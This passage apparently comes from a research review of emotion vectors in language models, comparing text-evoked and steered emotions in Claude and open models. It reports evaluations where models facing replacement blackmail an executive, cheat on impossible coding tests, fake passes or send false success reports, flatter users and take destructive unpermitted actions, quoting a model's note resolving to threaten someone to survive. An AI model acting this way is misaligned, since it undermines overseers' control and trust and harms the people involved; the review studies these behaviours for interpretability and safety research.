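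The two kinds of vector have different effects when used for steering. The researchers gave Claude the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time while it replied. With the present-speaker vector for "desperate", Claude begged to be allowed to go to a sick son's school. With the other-speaker vector for "angry", it apologised as if the user were upset, though the user had not complained. The other-speaker vector for "afraid" made it reassure the user that they were safe. However, the other-speaker vector for "surprised" made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership, and many of the published replies are garbled.

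Adding a story vector during Claude's reply should therefore work mostly like adding a present-speaker emotion. But the present speaker is not always the Assistant. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector and asked "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, Claude described a man who was begging and threatening suicide. When they added the same vector and asked how Claude itself felt, it said flatly that it was functional and responsive. Across twelve emotions, steering raised the probability of the matching emotion word in answers to both questions, but in the sampled replies Claude expressed the emotion less strongly when asked about itself. The emotion can be attributed to whoever the sentence is about, as it was to the invented customer in Dong and colleagues' story about a shop.

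While Claude processes a furious user's words, the user is the present speaker, so a story vector for anger should respond to those words. Once the Assistant's turn begins, the user becomes the other speaker, so a comparison at the colon after "Assistant" could miss the user's anger. Position also matters for steering, because adding the anger vector to the user's words should make the user seem angrier, while adding it from the colon onwards should make the reply angrier.

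### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in Claude's activations that would reveal a character's emotion at every token, even where the emotion didn't affect the words, much as a person who has received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They generated dialogues that opened with a description of how a character felt, then trained a probe to identify that emotion from the activations during the character's turns. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

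| What the character does after the description | Probe accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3 |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6 |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0 |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6 |

These figures are weaker evidence for a lasting state than they look, because the probe could have achieved them without one. In four of the five conditions, a single prompt generated both the description of the character's emotion and the character's words. The emotion could have left traces in the choice of words, even where the instructions were to hide it. For the neutral topics, the researchers attached an emotional introduction to emotionally neutral dialogues, which leaves less room for such traces. Accuracy fell by about half but was still nearly six times the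 chance level. However, the introduction named the emotion, and attention can carry information forward from an earlier word without the model maintaining anything like a mood.

When the researchers then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and even those activated it very weakly. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

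In a related experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotions that a character feels but does not show. They generated dialogues in which, for example, a desperate employee appears calm after losing a promotion, and built vectors for the hidden emotion. Instead, the vectors responded when someone denied or avoided an emotion that the context implied, as in "I am not angry". The researchers call them deflection vectors.

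The steering results support that interpretation. In one text, a friend offers help to David, whose grandmother has just died. Without steering, David admits he feels lost, but with the sadness-deflection vector added, he insists he is fine and only needs to be alone. If the vector represented hidden sadness, adding it should have made him sadder.

Researchers can also use these vectors to examine whether calm replies to angry users hide anger. When users insulted Claude, the anger-deflection vector was active during its reply and the story vector for anger was not. The researchers interpret this as Claude representing anger that the situation implied but the reply would not express. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, which also counts against reading them as concealed anger. The evidence is less certain because the deflection vectors also responded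 to some very positive prompts, which the researchers could not explain.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that their emotion vectors are local, meaning that at each token they represent the emotion most relevant to the current text and to what comes next. In a summary of the work, they say the vectors may follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story, then return to representing Claude's when the story ends. An assistant that sounds worried throughout a conversation may be repeatedly retrieving similar emotional information through attention. They leave open the possibility that a lasting state exists, either in a form their probes would miss, such as a nonlinear pattern, or in the stored information about earlier tokens that attention draws on.

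### Reading and adopting with the same vector

If the vectors are local, one vector can register someone else's emotion at one token and shape the model's own behaviour at another. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector responded first to an executive's begging email and later to Claude's own reasoning about its situation. So whether the vector represents an emotion that Claude reads or one that it adopts depends on the token and on what the model goes on to do.

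Claude's representation of another speaker's emotion also seems to include some of the reaction to it, which can be a different emotion. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector for anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. Those closest to the other-speaker vector for nervousness were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". The cosines are modest, since 0.36 corresponds to only 13 per cent of the squared length. They may also partly reflect the generated dialogues, because a model asked to write an angry person and a cheerful assistant may still make the assistant somewhat apologetic.

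The researchers' experiment on preferences comes closer to a causal test. They had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as writing poetry or formatting tables, and gave each activity a chess-style rating based on its wins and losses. They then added an emotion vector to the tokens describing some of the activities and left the alternatives unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector's ordinary activation predicted Claude's preferences, the more steering with that vector changed the ratings (r = 0.85).

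Here the researchers changed what Claude was reading, and its choices changed. This doesn't show that Claude adopted the emotion, since a person can avoid an activity that sounds hostile without becoming hostile. But when they asked Claude to describe an activity and added the "hostile" vector to the tokens that named it, Claude's own tone became hostile too. When the activity was explaining science in simple terms, Claude began by accusing the user of wanting it to "dumb it down".

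The spread depended on the vector's strength. Claude turned hostile when the added vector was 0.3 times the typical norm of the residual stream, but at 0.1 its description of the same activity stayed plain and factual. A user's hostile words may produce too weak a hostility signal on their own tokens to have the same effect.

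## Claude Sonnet 4.5: desperation from the situation and from steering

A threatening situation can activate Claude's "desperate" vector, and researchers can also add the vector directly. Sofroniew and colleagues examined both in the same tests of blackmail and cheating, so this is the closest comparison in a large model between an emotion evoked by text and the same emotion added by steering.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

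In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that the company is about to restrict or replace it, depending on the version of the test, and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. Alex can reason in private notes before replying. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmails anyone.

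In one run, activation of the "desperate" vector was low while the model read a news item and an email praising its work. It was high when the model read Kyle's begging email about the affair, and again when the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided to threaten him. It dropped when the model turned to the chief executive's praise. The threatening email was polite and carefully worded so that the threat could be denied.

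To test whether the vector's activation correlates with blackmail more generally, the researchers wrote six variations of the prompt and ran each one 50 times. The prompts that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activation, both on the prompt and at the colon after "Assistant". Because these readings are taken before the model starts its response, they are identical in all 50 runs of a prompt, so the comparison has six data points rather than 300. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe theirs as imperfect.

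They then steered the model throughout the test, at strengths of up to 0.1 times the typical norm of the residual stream. In the version where Alex faces replacement, a strength of 0.05 had these effects:

| Steering | Blackmail rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |

Adding the "desperate" vector made the private notes frantic. In one run the model wrote, "I have to threaten Kyle. It's my only chance to survive."

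Vectors for other emotions serve as controls. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so neither the disturbance from steering nor unpleasant emotion in general explains the increase from steering toward desperation. Adding "angry" raised the rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model angrily exposed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to threaten Kyle. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's notes became confident and contained few moral reservations.

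The most specific match between text and steering is an email to the whole company. When the researchers steered strongly away from "calm", the model often sent one instead of blackmailing Kyle, and it did the same in some unsteered runs with unusually low "calm" activation. We would expect this if low calm had the same effect whatever its source. But the researchers measured that activation over the model's own output, so the agitated email could partly explain the low readings.

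### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

For the second test, the researchers used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model can report this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. As the steering strength for "desperate" went from −0.1 to 0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. For "calm", it fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent. Most of the individual tasks followed this pattern.

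In one task, Claude had to write a function that adds up 100,000 numbers in 0.0001 seconds, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in each test list are evenly spaced, so a simple formula gives their sum almost at once. Without steering, Claude used this shortcut in 30 per cent of runs. At a steering strength of 0.05, it used the shortcut in every run when steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm", and in none when steered away from "desperate" or towards "calm".

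The "desperate" vector also responds to this situation without steering, even though nothing in the task mentions an emotion. In a run that ended in cheating, its activation was low while Claude read the task, rose as Claude's attempts failed, was high when Claude settled on the shortcut, and dropped when the tests passed. In a separate coding session, the vector became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The researchers found that session by looking through transcripts with high activation, so it shows that the vector can respond to this kind of pressure but not how often it does.

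Steering toward "desperate" did not always make Claude sound desperate. In a published transcript at strength 0.05, Claude calmly tries the built-in function, sees it fail and inspects the tests. It then writes code that checks whether ten of the numbers are evenly spaced and, if so, applies the formula to the whole list. This code would return the wrong total for a list with an irregular number further along. Steering away from "calm" led to a similar cheat, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

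In the calm transcript, Claude cheated without any visible sign of desperation. This counts against the idea that the vector works only by making desperate words more likely, with those words then leading the model to cheat. The vector does favour such words. When the researchers converted it directly into next-token scores, "urgent" and "bankrupt" were among the tokens it promoted most. Barenholtz, whose static word vectors can recognise emotions in stories, also leaves the effects of steering out of that comparison. The calm transcript is only one example, though, and the vector may have added something less emotional, such as pressure to finish.

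### Preferences across 35 emotions

The experiment on preferences compared text with steering for 35 emotions. Before steering, the activation of the "blissful" vector on the words for an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with Claude's preference ratings, while the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. Across the 35 emotions, these correlations closely matched the effects of steering (r = 0.85), so vectors that were more active on activities Claude liked also tended to make an activity more attractive when added. This match would be unexpected if text and steering acted on unrelated representations.

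A single dimension from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of this agreement. Claude's pleasantness ratings for the emotions had a correlation of 0.76 with how well each emotion's activation predicted preference. The researchers also chose the 35 emotions to include both strongly positive and strongly negative predictors, which tends to raise a correlation. The result is good evidence that text and steering share a representation of pleasantness, but weaker evidence that they share representations of 35 separate emotions.

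The match also depends on the layer. How strongly a text activated the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted Claude's preferences about equally well at every layer, but adding the vectors changed those preferences strongly only in the middle layers and very little in later ones.

The effects agree better in direction than in size. Working with a human as a genuine partner was rated 2,668 and had a "blissful" reading of 0.022, while helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583 and had a reading of −0.009. If these readings are cosine similarities, like others in the study, the two descriptions differ along the vector by about 0.031 times the norm of the residual stream. Steering added 0.5 times the norm, about 16 times as much, but raised ratings by only 212 points on average. If the effect scales proportionally, the natural difference would account for about 13 of the 2,085 points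 between the two activities.

That estimate is rough, partly because strong steering also distorts how the model reads the text. With "blissful" at 0.5, Claude's description of defrauding elderly people became a message about brightening someone's day. Even so, the vector probably explains only a small part of Claude's preference for one activity over the other. The blackmail and coding tests used a strength of 0.05, which is much closer to the differences that text produces. It is slightly less than the full range of "blissful" readings across the 64 activities, although the comparison involves a different emotion and different layers.

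### How far the parallel goes

The "desperate" vector came from stories about people, not AI agents facing replacement or failing tests, but it became active in both situations, and adding it produced more of the behaviour that followed. The "loving" vector showed a similar pattern with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was especially active in the overly supportive parts of Claude's replies to users with implausible beliefs, and adding it made the replies more supportive. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with "loving" added it called the ability "a profound gift". The simplest explanation is that text and steering change a representation that the same later computations use.

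Still, the experiments do not show how much of a prompt's effect comes from activating that representation. Changing a prompt can change the facts and incentives as well as the desperation. A shorter deadline, for example, might activate the "desperate" vector, but it also gives Alex less time to find an alternative to blackmail. The blackmail rate could therefore rise with the vector's activation even if the activation did not cause the increase.

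Steering away from "desperate" does not solve this problem, although it brought blackmail down to zero. The researchers subtracted a constant amount, not the amount that the threatening situation had added. The rise from 22 to 72 per cent is about 2.2 in log odds, and an equal fall from 22 per cent would leave about 3 per cent. An intervention that lowered the log odds by 2.2 would therefore nearly eliminate blackmail, whatever had caused the blackmail. If the researchers also steered while the model read its emails, the subtraction could have made Kyle seem less desperate too, and so less open to blackmail.

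Removing only the desperation that one prompt adds relative to another, as in the removal test described earlier, would give a much better estimate. Sofroniew and colleagues say that emotion representations are not the only cause of these behaviours.

### Concepts of emotion or working emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare the Claude findings with how emotions work in people. They argue that human emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, interprets a situation as a threat, then narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that Claude does something like the interpreting, but argue that its emotion representations only influence what it writes, as any other part of the context would, without reorganising how it processes information. In their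 view, Claude has learned concepts of emotions, which is not the same as having states that function as emotions.

They also note that brain research has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so they think a single vector for fear looks more like a learned concept. But the vector's consistency comes partly from the method, because averaging the activations over 1,200 stories always produces one vector, however much the stories differ.

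*Functional Emotion Without Character* takes a similar but milder view. It accepts steering as strong evidence that Claude uses the representations, but only in a "weak, role-neutral" way, because no experiment has shown that attention, memory and readiness to act change together.

Even if these critics are right, a prompt and a vector could still act on the same concept of desperation. Their criticism is more relevant to whether Claude adopts an emotion. The experiments measured only what Claude wrote and chose, so they cannot show whether steering also changed what it attended to or how long it deliberated.

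### Calm and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, contains some evidence about deliberation. The researchers collected coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. They cut off each transcript just before the action and steered an early version of the model while it continued the transcript.

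Adding vectors for pleasant states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, pleasant emotion vectors were also more active before a destructive action than before the model paused to think, and unpleasant ones were less active. In this model too, emotion vectors therefore relate to behaviour in the same way whether text or steering activates them, but here a calm state goes with worse behaviour.

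This partly answers Goldenberg and Gross, who name faster decisions as one of the changes emotions cause. But vectors for character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions, so the effect was not specific to emotions.

Desperation accompanied failure in this model too. In one session, a tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to work around the fault. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted its apology. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so the word itself may account for part of the "desperate" vector's activation.

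### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) contrasts the Mythos Preview card's finding that unpleasant emotions reduce destructive actions with its finding that desperation precedes cheating. Peiris suggests that a representation of the model's situation drives its behaviour, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action. Emotion vectors would capture part of this representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. On this account, "desperate" activation drops after the model finds a way to cheat because it now has a way forward, not because an emotion has passed.

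In one of Peiris's examples, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during genuine attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds it odd for a functional emotion to turn positive when the model has achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe to be right, so the example fits either account.

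The card's two findings also conflict less than they first appear to. Two unpleasant emotions can have different effects. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, adding "desperate" increased blackmail, and so did subtracting "nervous". Deliberation may also matter, because a model has to think to find a way round an impossible test but may delete a file because it hasn't thought enough. In reply to the first point, Peiris argues that a theory that lets each emotion have its own effect is hard to disprove.

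Peiris also argues that if desperation had caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5, the steered model should have sounded desperate. That does not follow, since people can act out of desperation without sounding desperate. Later, Peiris writes that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. But the tone stayed calm in the coding transcript, and steering made cheating more common.

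Peiris makes a stronger argument about the 171 emotion words. Probes built from these words' vectors cannot detect anything perpendicular to all 171. If the representation that causes cheating only partly overlaps with the "desperate" vector, adding that vector could also activate the representation, and steering would then increase cheating even though desperation was not the cause.

The card contains one relevant measurement, which compares the emotion vectors with a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to unsafe and risky code. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of features from a model's activations without labels chosen in advance. The emotion vectors closest to this feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Each had a cosine of about 0.13 with it, and so accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length. All the emotion vectors together could account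 for much more, as eight emotion vectors did for the tweet direction in Khan and colleagues' small model.

The same feature shows why steering may not reveal what a representation normally does. It was active while the model searched another program's memory for login credentials, but adding more of it reduced the search, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Subtracting it also reduced the search, because the model then stuck to ordinary methods. In a later card covering Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports internal evidence that the model represents reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

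The preference results may not carry over to later models either. Peiris reports that in the Mythos Preview card, the activation of emotion vectors on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, or emotional intensity, at 0.35 to 0.43 across several models, but with pleasantness at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors were tracking engagement. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, by contrast, pleasant emotions predicted preference and intense ones tended to predict dislike. Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Anthropic includes an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, which found that Mythos Preview's reports about harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to do.

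Peiris proposes applying both kinds of measurement to the same sessions to decide whether emotions or situations explain the model's behavior. The card uses learned features to analyse two cases in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris would add emotion probes to that analysis and track the learned features during the failed tasks. If a feature linked to cheating became active before "desperate" or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation accompanies the situation but does not cause the cheating.

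The order alone cannot establish what caused the cheating. A model has to represent its situation before that situation can activate the "desperate" component, so a situational feature could come first even if the "desperate" component then caused the cheating. Researchers would have to remove the "desperate" component, leave the situational feature in place, and see whether the model still cheated as often.

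## Open models: detection carries over, steering sometimes reverses

Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters, so several outside researchers have instead repeated parts of the study on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In nearly all of them, emotion vectors respond to emotional text. Adding a vector usually changes the tone of a model's writing, but the effect on its choices and misbehaviour varies, and in one study it was the opposite of what was expected.

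### Emotion vectors respond to emotional text

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the first part of the Claude study, with the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. Hong tested the model on twelve short messages that each implied an emotion, such as "My dog passed away" for sadness. For nine of them, the vector for the intended emotion was the most active of the twelve vectors. When Hong changed only a number in a message, such as a dose of Tylenol, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction.

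Hong reports cosine similarities from −1.5 to 2.0, but a cosine can only range from −1 to 1. The figures are probably projections that Hong did not divide by the length of the activations. Dividing would scale all twelve values for a message by the same factor, so the ranking of emotions would not change.

Hollowell had less success with Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no assistant training. The intended emotion did not rank first for any of the twelve messages, because some vectors had high readings regardless of the message. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed, and so treats the result as a lead to follow up. The measurement position may also have affected the results, since Hollowell measured at the end of the user's message rather than at the colon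 after "Assistant".

Similar emotions were hard to tell apart in ordinary text. Hollowell collected the 20 passages that most activated each of 16 fear-related vectors. The 320 activation peaks fell on only 72 different tokens, so a strong response from the "terrified" vector may mean little more than that the passage is about fear.

The best layer for reading emotions also differs between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) identifies the axis along which the 171 vectors differ most in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and compares each emotion's position on it with human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is). At the best layer, the correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. In Apertus, it was near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked at layer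 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which model had written the stories. With Apertus's stories, it fell to near zero by layer 18 and later recovered only to about 0.2.

Gemma may still distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar through all the layers, so valence may just have stopped being the largest difference between them. But the valence direction kept turning. Even between neighbouring layers, the cosine was at most about 0.55 in absolute value, so a vector taken from one layer might have little effect at another. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test this by steering.

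Jeong measured how well vectors for 20 emotions separate at different depths of SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model. A high average cosine between them means that the emotions are hard to distinguish:

| Depth in the network (per cent) | Average cosine between emotion vectors |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.960 |
| 50 | 0.357 |
| 75 | 0.407 |
| 100 | 0.930 |

Jeong attributes the poor separation at the two ends of the model to early layers mostly representing the current token and the last layers preparing the next one. Jeong therefore used the middle layer for every model, but four layers of one model are thin evidence for a general rule, and Gemma-4-E4B seems to be an exception.

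Even at the best layers, Jeong never found a negative cosine between opposites such as "happy" and "sad", and suggests that small models may not organise emotions by valence. Another possible explanation is that Jeong subtracted a neutral-text baseline, as Dong and colleagues did, which leaves a common part in every vector and raises the cosines. *Gemotions*, an independent replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, instead subtracted the average over all emotions, as the Claude study did, and found a cosine of −0.80 between "disturbed" and "smug".

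### What reversed in Llama

In Llama, as in Claude, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active on activities the model preferred. The correlation with Llama's preference ratings was 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". Hong then added vectors to the words describing 32 of the 64 activities and measured the change in the average rating of those 32.

The correlation between how well a vector predicted preference and how much adding it raised the ratings was 0.85 in Claude but −0.962 in Llama. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved the average in the expected direction. Hong says that 9 of 11 criteria passed, but the summary table lists ten as passing. One of those ten requires only a large steering correlation, whether positive or negative.

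Llama's vectors still detected pleasant activities and predicted its preferences, but the average effect of adding them reversed and was very small. Adding "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7, whereas in Claude "blissful" raised them by 212 and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Hong points out that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower, but that explains only part of the gap, since the pleasant vector's effect was 46 times smaller.

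Effects this small can still give a correlation of −0.962, because correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. It is also weaker evidence than 35 separate confirmations would be, because if the 35 vectors differ mainly in valence, one slight effect of valence would be enough to produce the correlation.

Hong proposes that pleasant vectors slightly increase Llama's preference for helpful activities but greatly reduce its preference for harmful ones, which lowers the average. Twelve of the 32 steered activities were aversive, misaligned or unsafe. In an earlier, smaller run without the misaligned and unsafe categories, all ten emotion vectors had the expected effect. Adding the "grateful" vector raised ratings by 0.5 points in that run but lowered them by 4.5 in the full run. The vectors from the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.95, so a change in the vectors is unlikely to explain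 the reversal.

That comparison is the only test of the explanation, and the runs differed in more than the categories. Hong doesn't report rating changes separately for harmful and harmless activities, which would show directly whether the explanation is right. Hong also writes that adding "content" lowered the ratings of most activities. If so, ratings for some of the 20 others must have fallen too, which the explanation doesn't predict.

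The choice of layer may also explain the reversal. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, while Claude's preferences responded mainly to steering in the middle layers. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) steered the same Llama model at layer 16 and found an effect in the expected direction.

In their experiment, the model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, and writes a few sentences about its experience on each visit. They add a pleasant or unpleasant vector during visits to one zone, then switch it off and ask the model to choose a zone. Pleasant steering made the steered zone more attractive. This may have been because the model's descriptions of that zone sounded happier, so Berg and Kaiser ran a second version in which the model wrote every description without steering. They added the vector only while the model reread the passages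 about one zone, so the words were identical in every condition and only the stored information about earlier tokens differed.

The vector still shifted the choice in five of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and the shift was larger at higher strengths. It had no robust effect in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Valence can therefore shift Llama's choices in the expected direction, at least when the options have no meaning of their own. A pleasant vector added to the description of something harmful might work differently, so both the layer and Hong's choice of activities remain plausible explanations.

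In this experiment, the vector seems to mark the zone as good or bad for anyone, which is closer to the model reading an emotion as content than to adopting it. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and the vector shifted the model's predictions just as much for someone who had never been to either zone.

### Effects on tone and on misbehaviour

Jeong steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. In all nine, the activations moved towards the intended emotion, but adding a vector almost guarantees that. An outside emotion classifier provides better evidence, because it uses only the text. It detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. Too much steering ruined the text, and Llama 3.2 3B became incoherent at a strength of 0.05. Claude tolerated that strength in the blackmail test, but Jeong added the vector at every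 layer, so the total steering was probably much stronger.

Changing what a model does has proved harder. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 runs per condition:

| Steering | Blackmail rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Away from "calm" | 91 |
| Towards "desperate" | 89 |
| None | 86 |
| Towards "calm" | 82 |

The order is as expected, but even the 9-point gap between the extremes could be due to chance (its standard error is about 5 points). *Gemotions* points to the high starting rate, which left little room for an increase. But there was plenty of room for a decrease, and adding "calm" lowered the blackmail rate by only 4 points, whereas in Claude it eliminated blackmail.

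The direction of an effect can also depend on the task. *Emotion steering moves cheat* is a forum post by a single author about Gemma-2-2B, which the forum automatically rejected under its ban on AI-written text. The model has one last attempt at an impossible coding test and faces shutdown if it fails. Each version of the task offers a different way to cheat. The author steered with a combination of "calm" and "confident":

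| Way to cheat | No steering | Towards calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting to fake a pass | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy the answer from a file | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Send a false report of success | 56% | 43% | Not tested |

In the first task, the two directions had opposite effects on cheating. In the second, both reduced it, which suggests that steering disrupted the behaviour in some more general way. The measured cheating rates are uncertain. When AI judges scored the same later batch of unsteered responses to the first task, one found cheating in 80 per cent of them and another in 33 per cent.

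### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

The same author trained a probe that distinguished the model's cheating responses from its honest ones. If the model relied on the probe's direction, subtracting that direction at every token should have reduced cheating. Across three conditions, the average change in cheating was zero according to one judge and a 9-point drop according to the other, with almost all of the drop coming from one condition. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, these results rule out a large, consistent reduction but not a modest one.

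The probe may have detected the cheating itself rather than its cause. When the model cheated, the probe's reading peaked about halfway through the response. By then the model may already have committed to cheating, in which case removing the signal would not stop it.

Another probe, trained to predict cheating from readings taken before the response began, scored 0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but fell to chance on conditions that were not in its training data. As in Claude's blackmail test, these readings are the same in every run of a given prompt, so the probe could only have learned to tell the conditions apart. It is useless for steering because it did not identify anything related to the decision to cheat.

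A probe's direction can also include information irrelevant to the emotion. Suppose one number in the activations equals a text's anger plus some noise, and a second number contains only that noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which recovers the anger exactly. Steering along the probe's direction would then raise the first number and lower the second, even though the second is unrelated to anger and later layers may use it for something else. Emotion vectors are less prone to this because they are differences between average activations, which in this example would differ only in the first number.

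Emotion vectors can still contain unrelated components, which may affect steering more than detection. Khan and colleagues took the direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two small Qwen models and added it while the models judged the sentiment of reviews. This direction had less effect than the most effective of 50 random directions. After they removed components common in neutral text, it had more effect than all 50. Removing those components did not consistently improve how well the emotion vectors detected sentiment.

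The layer also matters. A late layer can be good for detection because the model has already interpreted the text, but few layers remain to act on a change. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the layer they extracted their pain vector from was too late for steering. When they added the vector at a different layer, all 25 models followed a similar progression as the strength increased, although some broke down at a third of the strength that others tolerated.

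Finally, a model may store the same information in several places. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tried to change which emotion a model named by replacing its activations with those from another text. Replacing the output of attention or the feed-forward networks rarely worked, even across five layers. Replacing the residual stream often worked, but only over several consecutive layers. Removing one direction at one layer may therefore leave enough information elsewhere for the model to behave as before.

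### Exchanging directions between datasets

Maheswaran and Desarkar also tested whether emotion directions detect emotion only in the kind of text used to build them. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they built directions for up to six emotions from tweets, dialogues, people's descriptions of events, and scenarios written by a language model. They then took pairs of texts in which only one expressed a given emotion, such as anger, and checked whether that text projected further along the anger direction than the other, as it would half the time by chance.

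Directions from the generated scenarios worked about as well on the other datasets as those datasets' own directions. On tweets in Llama, the scenario direction for anger was 86 per cent accurate and the tweets' own direction 86.5 per cent. For fear, the scenario direction did better, at 77.5 per cent against 72.5. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result, which inflates both directions' scores. Directions from different datasets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onwards, although some pointed in opposite directions in Gemma's early layers.

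This is good evidence that a model detects basic emotions similarly across different kinds of text, so a match between a prompt and a vector is less likely to depend on the style of one dataset. However, the exchange works only within a single model. Jeong notes that a vector cannot move to another model without a learned conversion, even when the emotions are arranged similarly in both models.

Maheswaran and Desarkar did not steer with the exchanged directions, and two directions that detect anger equally well might still change a reply differently. Their prompts also asked the model to identify the emotion in a text, and they took the activations at the last token, where the model was about to answer. The shared direction could therefore partly represent "the answer is anger". An angry user's message would not necessarily activate that representation if the model's task were to help with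 a refund.

Asking Llama to identify a tweet's emotion affected how accurately a trained classifier could detect that emotion in the model's last layer. The classifier's accuracy was 54 per cent when the prompt contained only the tweet, 79 per cent when it also asked for the emotion, and 56 per cent with a longer version of the same request.

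## Emotion circuits: vectors taken from instructions to express an emotion

An instruction to express an emotion should be the easiest of the four kinds of emotional prompt to match with a vector, because researchers can build the vector from the instruction's effects on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such vectors for Llama 3.2 3B in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. They then traced the vectors to individual neurons and attention heads, and used those components to make the model sound emotional without an instruction.

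### Six replies to every event

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral scenarios from everyday life, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The resulting 480 texts contain no explicit emotion words. Llama replied to each text six times, with system prompts such as "Always reply in anger" that were identical except for the emotion (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust). In one case, it was told to reply angrily to a user whose brainstorming session had led to a successful product launch plan.

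GPT-4o-mini then judged that the tone of 98.85 per cent of the replies matched the instruction. For these matching replies, the researchers plotted the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer. In the first layer, the six points for each event overlapped. From layer 9 of 28, the points began to form a separate cluster for each emotion. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear, while happiness and surprise stood apart.

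### How much of the match the method builds in

Let *h*(*e*, *i*) be the activations when the model must express emotion *e* about event *i*. The researchers subtracted the average over the six emotions for the same event:

*d*(*e*, *i*) = *h*(*e*, *i*) − mean of *h* over the six emotions for event *i*

They averaged *d* over all the events to get a vector for each emotion and scaled it to length 1. The vector therefore points in the direction of the average shift the prompts cause, measured against the other emotions rather than a neutral prompt. Its cosine with that shift is 1 by construction, apart from small corrections.

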